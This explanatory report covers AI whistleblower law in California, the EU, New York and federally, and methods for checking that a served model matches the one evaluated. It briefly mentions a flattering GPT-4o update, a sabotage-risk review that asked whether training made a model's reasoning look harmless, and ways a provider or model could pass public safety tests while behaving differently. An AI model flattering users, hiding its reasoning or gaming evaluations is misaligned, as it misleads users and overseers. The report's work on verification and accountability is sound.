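These rules about proof matter because employers seldom admit to retaliation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would make such a case easier to argue, but only if the employee had reported a violation or a catastrophic danger, and concerns about child safety might be neither.

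The engineer and the sales employee may also wait a long time for an answer from the state, because SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to investigate an employee's report or reply to it. The law does require developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a missing filter isn't such an incident unless serious harm follows. The company can therefore lawfully switch the filter back on without telling the state, unless its own framework requires more.

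### The same filter in Dublin

If the same two people worked in the company's Dublin office, their jobs would not affect their rights. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that protecting relatives would be useful in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

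The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act, but only from 2 August 2026. Anyone who reported a breach earlier had to show that it also fell under another area the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection.

The employees would first have difficulty identifying a breach, because the EU's AI Act contains no general ban on misleading public statements about safety. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (broadly, the risk of large-scale harm), secure their models, and report serious incidents. Leaving a weapons filter off may breach the duty to reduce risk, whatever the system card states, but a wrong test result in the card may not breach any duty if the company manages the risk properly.

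The European Commission can, however, fine these developers for breaking their duties or for giving false information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. If the company in the example had signed, the AI Office would probably have a description of the filter that it could compare with the employees' report.

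Signatories also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The last example goes further than SB 53 because it also mentions workers who publish such information. But these examples are indicators, not separate duties, so a company could miss one and still claim a healthy culture. The Code suggests publishing the whistleblower policy as one way to make it available, but DeepMind's full policy remains unpublished although Google has signed the Code.

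The two employees could report to the company, to a national authority or directly to the AI Office, which opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language and lets whistleblowers remain anonymous while they answer questions and follow progress through a secure inbox. A national authority must generally acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower how it is responding within three months, or six in justified cases. California sets no such deadlines for its attorney general.

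The directive would also protect the employees if they went public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action by the deadline. They could go public without reporting to an authority first if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They could also do so if reporting to an authority carried a risk of retaliation or had little prospect of success, for instance because somebody might destroy the evidence.

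A missing weapons filter could plausibly count as an imminent danger, but the company would argue that the danger was remote, and an employee who went straight to a newspaper could lose their job if a court agreed. Reporting to an authority first is safer. The directive's deadlines bind national authorities, and it is less clear how they apply to someone who reports only to the AI Office. Reporting to a national authority as well would reduce that uncertainty.

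The San Francisco employees could also write to the AI Office, but they might have no protection under EU or California law. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, which may not cover an employment contract in California. And California's courts might not treat a European body as a "government agency" under a state employment law. Someone in this position should probably report to a California authority first.

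### New York and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about AI safety. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups New York with California and Illinois as states that have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

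The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but New York employees may still be better protected than Californians. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and lets people report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. The danger can be to a single person. A sales employee in a New York office could therefore report the missing filter as a danger, which the colleague in San Francisco can't do. New Yorkers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to an authority.

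No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May 2025, would change this. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

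The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or managers with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer couldn't avoid them through a nondisclosure or arbitration agreement.

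The bill would cover some discrepancies much more clearly than others. It would cover any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, so an employee who knew that a model's security was weaker than the company claimed could report it without proving any wider danger. It would also cover violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Both employees in the example could probably report the missing filter as such a failure, particularly if managers already knew about it and had done nothing.

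The bill doesn't list false statements as reportable in themselves. An employee who knew that a company had tested the wrong version of a model, but saw no danger in it, would have to identify a federal law that the company's statement had broken. The bill doesn't cover violations of state law either, so a breach of SB 53 wouldn't be enough. Sayidali and colleagues urge Congress to widen the current proposals before passing them. Adding materially false statements about safety testing or safeguards would be useful, because employees could then report the facts without also having to prove a danger.

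Congress could also weaken the state laws that such reports now depend on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, belongs to a package that would have moved the rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. By November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress replaces SB 53, the sales employee's protection will depend on whether the new law also makes it unlawful to break a published framework.

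### Reporting to the SEC

A false safety claim can also be a fraud on investors, which employees can report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whether the company is publicly traded or privately held and selling shares. The claim has to be material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Anthropic's statements about the automated-research threshold in its November 2026 filings might well be material, since investors could expect the threshold to affect the company's prospects and regulation. A false claim that a filter was running, when it was off for a week on one cloud service, might not be material, even if the lapse was dangerous. The SEC protects investors and isn't set up to judge whether a safeguard works.

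In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees against retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Digital Realty, which owns data centres, fired Paul Somers, an executive, soon after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He sued under the Act, which offers double back pay and direct access to a federal court, but he had not reported to the SEC before he was fired, so the Act did not protect him.

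Under the ruling, employees who report internally first, as most companies recommend, can lose Dodd-Frank's protection. Suppose the San Francisco engineer discovers that the missing filter contradicts a statement to investors, reports it through the company's hotline and is fired the next day. The engineer has no claim under Dodd-Frank, but would have had one by writing to the SEC first. The SEC has since specified that the report must be in writing and must come before the retaliation. An employee who wants this protection can report to the SEC and then to the company on the same day.

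An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, does protect internal reports of fraud against shareholders, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. Someone at a private AI company who reports only to a manager may therefore fall outside both federal laws and have to rely on state law. Employees covered by the 2002 act have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

The SEC offers a financial incentive that the California and EU routes lack. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10% to 30% of the money. The SEC also forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it, which helps former employees who signed one.

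### Enforcement up to December 2026

No authority is publicly known to have penalised an AI developer under SB 53 for a false statement about its safeguards. On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still described California as being at the beginning of implementation. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Emergency Services at first offered only contact details while it prepared an official system for incident reports.

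California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that the attorney general is willing to sue a major developer. An employee's report about a missing filter would be harder to pursue, because state investigators would have to establish what was running on the company's servers on a given date. LawAI argues that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialist expertise for such work. Ziosi similarly concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

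The European Commission is not known to have opened a case or imposed a fine because of a report to the AI Office's whistleblower tool. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used the tool, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026 and would have good reason to keep a whistleblower's report confidential during an investigation.

California should soon publish the first official figures on staff reports. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual, anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary need not include reports from other staff, so if the sales employee reports the missing filter and the engineer doesn't, it may omit the case.

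## Whether staff use these channels, and what silence shows

In 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no staff reports about one part of its safety framework. No other leading AI developer appears to have given any figure for staff reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines an Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, such as the Claude Opus 4 system card. According to the review, Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

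### A narrow zero

Anthropic's answer covers less than METR's question. If an employee had reported a wrong figure in the system card without alleging a breach of the RSP, Anthropic could have left that report out and still answered truthfully. The answer also leaves out biological weapons, which the sabotage report doesn't cover. When METR published its review in October 2025, Anthropic's biological filters had been off on its contractor platforms for about five months. There is no sign that anyone had reported this by then, but Anthropic could have given METR the same answer if someone had.

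Even a complete count of RSP reports could miss complaints about cybersecurity safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cybersecurity isn't one of the four threat models in the RSP and has no threshold there, although it drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August report than any other subject. An employee who thought Anthropic had misdescribed a cybersecurity safeguard might therefore use the company's broader whistleblowing policy instead.

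A follow-up question from METR also exposed a mistake that no employee had reported. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its draft. The people who gave the first answer presumably believed it, and staff can't report a mistake that none of them has noticed.

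METR also tried to question staff directly. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees in private. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. Private interviews are a good method because employees can answer questions without having to decide to start a complaint. But one interview is very little evidence about a company of that size.

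AIWI describes Anthropic's answer to METR as informal. METR recommended a more systematic approach to safety incidents, in which Anthropic would put more effort into recording them and sharing the records with reviewers if it wants to argue that it has found no worrying ones.

### Who reports in other industries

Research on ordinary companies offers some guidance on interpreting a low number of reports. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX, which now runs Anthropic's hotline. The researchers compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and fines the company later faced.

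In an article about the research, Stubben and Welch report that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. This suggests that a high number of reports is often a sign that staff trust the channel and managers deal with problems early, and that a board should be more worried than reassured by a number near zero.

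The study doesn't prove that reporting caused the improvement, since a well-run company might attract more reports and break fewer laws. Most hotline reports are about everyday matters such as harassment or expenses. A company could have a busy hotline for those and still hear nothing about a false sentence in a system card, which few employees could notice.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. They credited employees with 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% of those in other industries.

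In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed a fraud, that person claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure or to have lost much of their role. These are the employees' own accounts, and they come only from cases that became public. The data therefore leave out people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, as well as people who noticed a fraud and kept quiet.

### Three percentages that advocates quote

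Advocates for whistleblowers in AI often cite three other figures, which sound alike but measure different things.

AIWI says that 75% of insiders report internally before they go to a regulator, and gives this as the share of successful cases at the SEC in 2021. In its annual reports, the SEC calculated the share among insiders who had won an award for their tip, and it included people who hadn't reported internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The figure is good evidence that even people who end up at the SEC usually report to their employer first. It can't show how often internal reports succeed, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has much less reason to go to the SEC.

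The other two figures are about retaliation. AIWI states that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. In its later assessment of OpenAI's policy, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that puts the share above 90% for corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI doesn't give the number of cases or the years covered for either figure.

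These figures describe what people who suffered retaliation had done beforehand, not the chance that someone who reports internally will suffer it. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 to their company first and 50 to a regulator first, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Then 95 of the 100 retaliation cases involve people who reported internally first, although both groups faced the same risk.

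If only 750 of the 1,000 had first reported internally, as the SEC's figure for award winners might suggest, the same 95 cases would mean a risk of about 13% for them and 2% for the others. But award winners and victims of retaliation are different groups, so combining the two figures doesn't give a reliable estimate. Reporting internally plausibly adds some risk, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

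### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which can be worth more than years of salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity (equity they had already earned). The policy, which Rocket Drew of The Information describes as "under-the-radar", became widely known through Kelsey Piper's reporting at Vox.

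Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then removed the provision from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The threat could still have led people to sign and stay quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out, and their silence would have left no trace.

The open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared the next month. The signatories argued that AI companies hold information about risks that governments and the public lack, and that confidentiality agreements left staff with nobody to tell except the company itself. All four of the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The letter asks companies to make four commitments:

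- They won't use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
- They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They won't retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other ways of raising them have failed.

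A second dispute followed in July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, when insiders said OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were so restrictive that they seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its Raising Concerns Policy a few months later.

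### What has changed since the letter

Companies have done the most to meet the first request. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that its agreements with staff no longer include non-disparagement clauses unless they bind both the company and the employee. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

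Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of global public policy, published a memoir about the company, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. When she appeared on stage in London in 2025, according to Transformer, she pointedly stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. An engineer at Meta who is thinking of speaking publicly would probably consider her case, even though her book isn't about AI safety.

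OpenAI and Anthropic now have anonymous hotlines, but neither company meets the part of the letter's second request that asked for reports to go to an independent organisation with technical expertise.

The fourth request, for protection when someone goes public, has made the least progress. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about disclosures to outsiders, including journalists and regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy fully protects such disclosures under every condition the institute listed, then added that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. In another answer, it said its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. An employee therefore could not safely rely on the first answer when talking to a newspaper. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure, and Anthropic and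 Meta 0.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, which means the company can dismiss them at almost any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful. An employee who loses the job also loses unvested equity, even without an exit agreement. Employment contracts also commonly preserve management's discretion, which weakens any promise not to retaliate. AIWI advises staff to check their equity agreements for terms that let the company take shares back.

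Anonymity protects employees less when few people know the information they are reporting. If only three engineers can see the settings of a weapons filter, a report that describes those settings narrows the suspects to three, even if the hotline hides the sender's name. An employee can make the report vaguer, but then an investigator may not be able to act on it. Managers can also retaliate slowly, through a poor review or a dull assignment a year later. The AI Safety Index gave none of its nine companies any credit for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after a case closes.

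Staff may also doubt that a report will achieve anything, or not know where to send one. AIWI writes that many employees don't know their company has a reporting system until it is too late. An AI company that AIWI has not named sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to make such systems public. The letter is unlikely to have encouraged any of the company's staff who heard about it to report concerns.

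James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article, has worked with many whistleblowers. He found that nearly all of them had raised the problem informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel without success before they approached the media. Journalists mostly meet people for whom these channels failed, so his experience can't show how often the channels work. It does suggest that by the time an outsider hears about a problem, somebody inside the company has probably known about it for a while.

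### Whether to report internally first

Companies ask staff to raise concerns internally, which is reasonable for many discrepancies. Colleagues may know of an innocent explanation, and only the company can switch a filter back on. After an outside tip about contractors' unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes, which no regulator could have done.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, instead advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass complaints to the government. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers before the SEC. He has presumably seen mostly internal reports that ended badly, since people whose employers treated them fairly seldom need his help. But the advice also has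 a legal basis that doesn't depend on his experience. Under the Digital Realty ruling, an employee who reports only internally can lose a federal protection.

AIWI takes a middle position, recommending that insiders see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern and then decide whether to report it internally. It suggests asking whether senior managers are likely not to know about the problem, whether fixing it would suit their commercial aims, and how the company has treated people who spoke up before. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information.

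AIWI's questions separate two situations that the general advice treats alike. An engineer who finds that a routine update has turned off a filter has probably found something that managers don't know about and would want to fix. Telling the team at once, in writing, is sensible, and waiting a week to see a lawyer could leave a dangerous gap open. An engineer who finds a message in which an executive approved a statement knowing it was false should see a lawyer first, because the executive already knows and has a reason to find out who else does.

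Many cases begin as the first kind and turn into the second. For example, an engineer reports a fault, the team repairs it, and then a manager decides not to correct the published statement. The engineer might then benefit from legal advice before making a second, more formal report.

### How much silence is worth

Outsiders sometimes find the absence of complaints reassuring because they assume somebody would have spoken up if a company's safety claims were false. A simple calculation shows when this is a good argument.

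Suppose *n* people know about a discrepancy and each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five people who each have a 20% chance of reporting, this is about 67%.

The less likely staff are to report false claims, the less their silence shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published safety claims are false, and five people know about each false one. If each person has a 20% chance of reporting, about 33 false claims go unreported, as do all 900 accurate ones. An unreported claim then has about a 3.5% chance of being false (33 of 933), compared with 10% for all the claims. If each person has only a 5% chance of reporting, about 77 false claims go unreported, and the chance falls only to 7.9%.

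| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance that the claim is false, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 0.8% |

These inputs, including the 10% starting point, are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured *p* at an AI company. The calculation is useful mainly because it requires anyone who relies on silence as evidence to state how many people knew and how likely they were to speak.

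For most of the eleven months, perhaps none of the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's contractor platforms knew both that the biological filters were off and that Anthropic had said they were on. If so, their silence doesn't show whether staff would report a discrepancy they knew about. The gap still mattered because, according to The Next Web, Anthropic itself believed that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

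The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful. Colleagues share a manager, hear the same stories about earlier complaints and talk to one another. Suppose that half of all teams trust the reporting channel, so that each member has a 40% chance of using it, and that members of the other teams never use it. The average is still 20%. But with five people who know, silence now lowers the chance of a false claim only to 5.6%, because much of the silence comes from teams that would never report anything. Adding people also helps less than the table suggests because each person in a large group may assume that someone else has already reported the problem.

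The calculation also assumes that nobody reports a discrepancy that doesn't exist, but employees do make mistakes. If they mistakenly reported 30% of the accurate claims, silence in the example with five people and a 20% chance would lower the figure to 4.9% instead of 3.5%.

All of this applies to someone who would know of any report, such as a director who receives them all. Outsiders know only that they haven't heard of one. If a company keeps all its reports confidential, outsiders will hear nothing whether five people reported or none did, so their estimate should stay at 10%. Even if one discrepancy report in ten became public, hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to 9.4%.

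A company could make its silence more informative by publishing the numbers that AIWI asks for, including zeros, and stating which subjects the counts cover. It could also measure how willing its staff are to speak up. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice to publish an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its record of reporting culture at the nine companies mentions no such survey.

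## Testing whether the running model is the one described

Staff may keep quiet about a false statement or never notice it, so outsiders have good reason to check the model itself. Anyone with an account can send it prompts and compare the answers with what the developer published. If the developer cooperates, outsiders can also use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which model and software it has loaded.

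### A refusal rate that looks too low

Suppose a system card reports that a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a public set of prompts, and a tester suspects that the version on sale refuses only 95%. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of accusing the developer wrongly, and an 80% chance of catching the lower rate if it is real. With *p*₀ = 0.98 and *p*₁ = 0.95, a standard approximation based on the normal distribution gives the number of prompts:

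*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The constant 1.645 sets the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction is about 0.414 and the bottom is 0.03, so *n* is about 190. With 190 prompts, the tester should see the model answer about four requests if the card is right, and nine or ten if the suspicion is right. With so few failures, the approximation gives a slightly low number of prompts. An exact calculation gives 226, and the tester would raise the alarm if the model answered nine or more.

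Smaller differences take far more prompts to detect, about 1,400 to tell 98% from 97%. The prompts must be independent, because fifty rewordings of one question about nerve gas mostly measure the same thing. The calculation also treats the published 98% as exact. If the tester had to estimate the rate for both the old and new versions, telling 98% from even 95% would take about 460 prompts for each.

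### What else could explain the result

A measured refusal rate of 95% doesn't yet show that the developer changed the model. The difference could come from errors by the grader, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a refusal. If the model refuses 98% of the requests and the tester's grader mistakes 3% of those refusals for answers, the measured rate will be 95.1%, so grading errors would account for nearly the whole gap.

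Settings can have a similar effect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, lists several that honest providers change without documenting them, including default system prompts and temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tester who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether a poor benchmark score comes from a high temperature or a different model. The developer may also have measured refusals with its filters on, while the tester's account has permission to bypass some of them.

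The model may also have changed since the developer tested it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that when a result fails to replicate, an outsider can't tell whether the claim was false, the method differed, or the model was updated under the same name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within four days, keeping the name GPT-4o throughout.

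OpenAI has offered customers a label, the system fingerprint, to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels over two months in 2026 by repeatedly sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. The steadiest, a dated version that customers treat as fixed, returned 37 different labels, and the most common appeared on only 18.8% of the answers. The label may also vary with hardware or serving software, and OpenAI hasn't published its precise meaning, so the 37 labels don't show that OpenAI changed the model 37 times. But a tester can't use the label to confirm that the model is the same as last month's. OpenAI now marks the label as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

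*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one it had evaluated, although all nine gave their models dated or versioned names and seven published quantitative safety results. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent tests. The study covers only public information, so it would miss private arrangements with evaluators.

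If a tester's results differ from the published ones, the tester can rule out some innocent explanations by using the developer's published settings and grader. A gap that remains is a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the developer made a false claim.

A pass is also hard to interpret, because the developer knows which prompts are public. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A model could also pass without any dishonesty if the public prompts ended up in its training data and it learned to refuse those in particular. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping a second set of prompts private and changing it over time. If the model does well on the public set and badly on the private one, the public result is probably misleading.

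### Comparing whole answers

A refusal rate reduces each answer to yes or no, so two quite different models could have the same rate. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses the full text. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under suspicion, collects several answers to each, and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

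MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *b* and *b*′ are two from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, as do two from the service, but one answer from each match at only 17. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero.

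To find out whether a statistic of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a watermarked or quantised model (one stored at lower numerical precision to save money), though it was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision. It also had a better than even chance of detecting extra training after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This could be useful for checking safety documents, because developers sometimes make small training changes between the final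 tests and the release.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 31. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's weights by as much as a different model would, but the test can't show what the provider had changed or whether the change made the model less safe. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses his connection to the company and states that it saw the results only when everyone else did.

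Cai and colleagues tried to defeat such tests. When they sent only 20% of requests to a quantised copy, the MMD test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Classifiers they trained to tell quantised models from the originals by their writing did no better than guessing. Log probabilities, which show how likely a model considers each possible next token, gave a much clearer signal. But the tester needs a reference copy to compare them with, and some companies, including Anthropic, didn't provide log probabilities at the time.

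### Closed models and the missing reference

Researchers have since made the tests cheaper and harder to fool. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts whose answers shift sharply when a model changes even slightly. It detects changes about as well as methods that use more than the model's text output, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. *API-TAIL* targets providers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution produces a few answers that are very unlike the claimed model's.

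*KBF* (2026) reports that its test detected all 155 attempted substitutions and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest services. However, 16 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false alarm as flagging a service that runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. A low rate under that definition wouldn't show how often the test flags an honest provider that uses a different system prompt, so that has to be measured separately.

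Much of this work is about resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't sell them. Of the 24 model endpoints they checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that such differences don't identify the cause, and that even a close match with another model doesn't prove the reseller was using it.

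A tester can at least compare each reseller with the official service. But if the question is whether OpenAI itself is running the model it evaluated, the official service is what the tester doubts. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through Azure, but as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, customers can't tell whether another provider's copy is the same model, so the tester can't use that copy as a trusted reference either. Llama doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download Meta's weights and run them. With a closed model, a tester can compare this month's answers with last month's to detect a change. But if the developer released the wrong version on the first day, both sets of answers would come from that version and the test would find nothing.

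Outside evaluators can rerun their tests after a release, so they could supply the missing reference by saving a few hundred answers from the version they were given, together with the settings. The developer would still have to tell them which filters and system prompt applied each time, and a dishonest developer could recognise their accounts. But saving the answers takes so little effort that evaluators should probably do it routinely.

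### How attestation works

Attestation removes the need to infer a model's identity from its behaviour. For example, a customer could use it to check whether a cloud service runs the same combination of model and weapons filter that an evaluator tested.

1. During the test, the evaluator records a hash of the model's weights, the filter, the system prompt and the relevant settings, and publishes it with the results. The hash works as a fingerprint, because altering any of these files would change it.
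2. The developer loads the system into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter.
3. The hardware and its start-up software measure what they load by computing the hash again.
4. The hardware signs this measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. It includes a fresh random number from the customer so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
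5. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash that the evaluator published.

If the hash of the model the service loaded matches the hash of the tested model, the customer knows they are the same. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this much stronger evidence than querying the model, because a developer could train a new version to imitate the old one on known prompts but couldn't give it the same hash.

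A matching hash shows which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes this point about attestation, which it applies to services that relay requests between customers and models. Somebody also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash.

The result also depends on what the hash covers. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months because of a flag in the settings. A hash of the weights alone would have matched the whole time. If the hash had also covered the flag, and the platforms had run on attested hardware, anyone who checked could have seen the mismatch on the first day.

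### A working prototype and its cost

Auditing a closed model is also difficult because the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having both sides send their encrypted files to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A public log stores the statement. When a customer later uses the model on protected hardware, each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model and its score.

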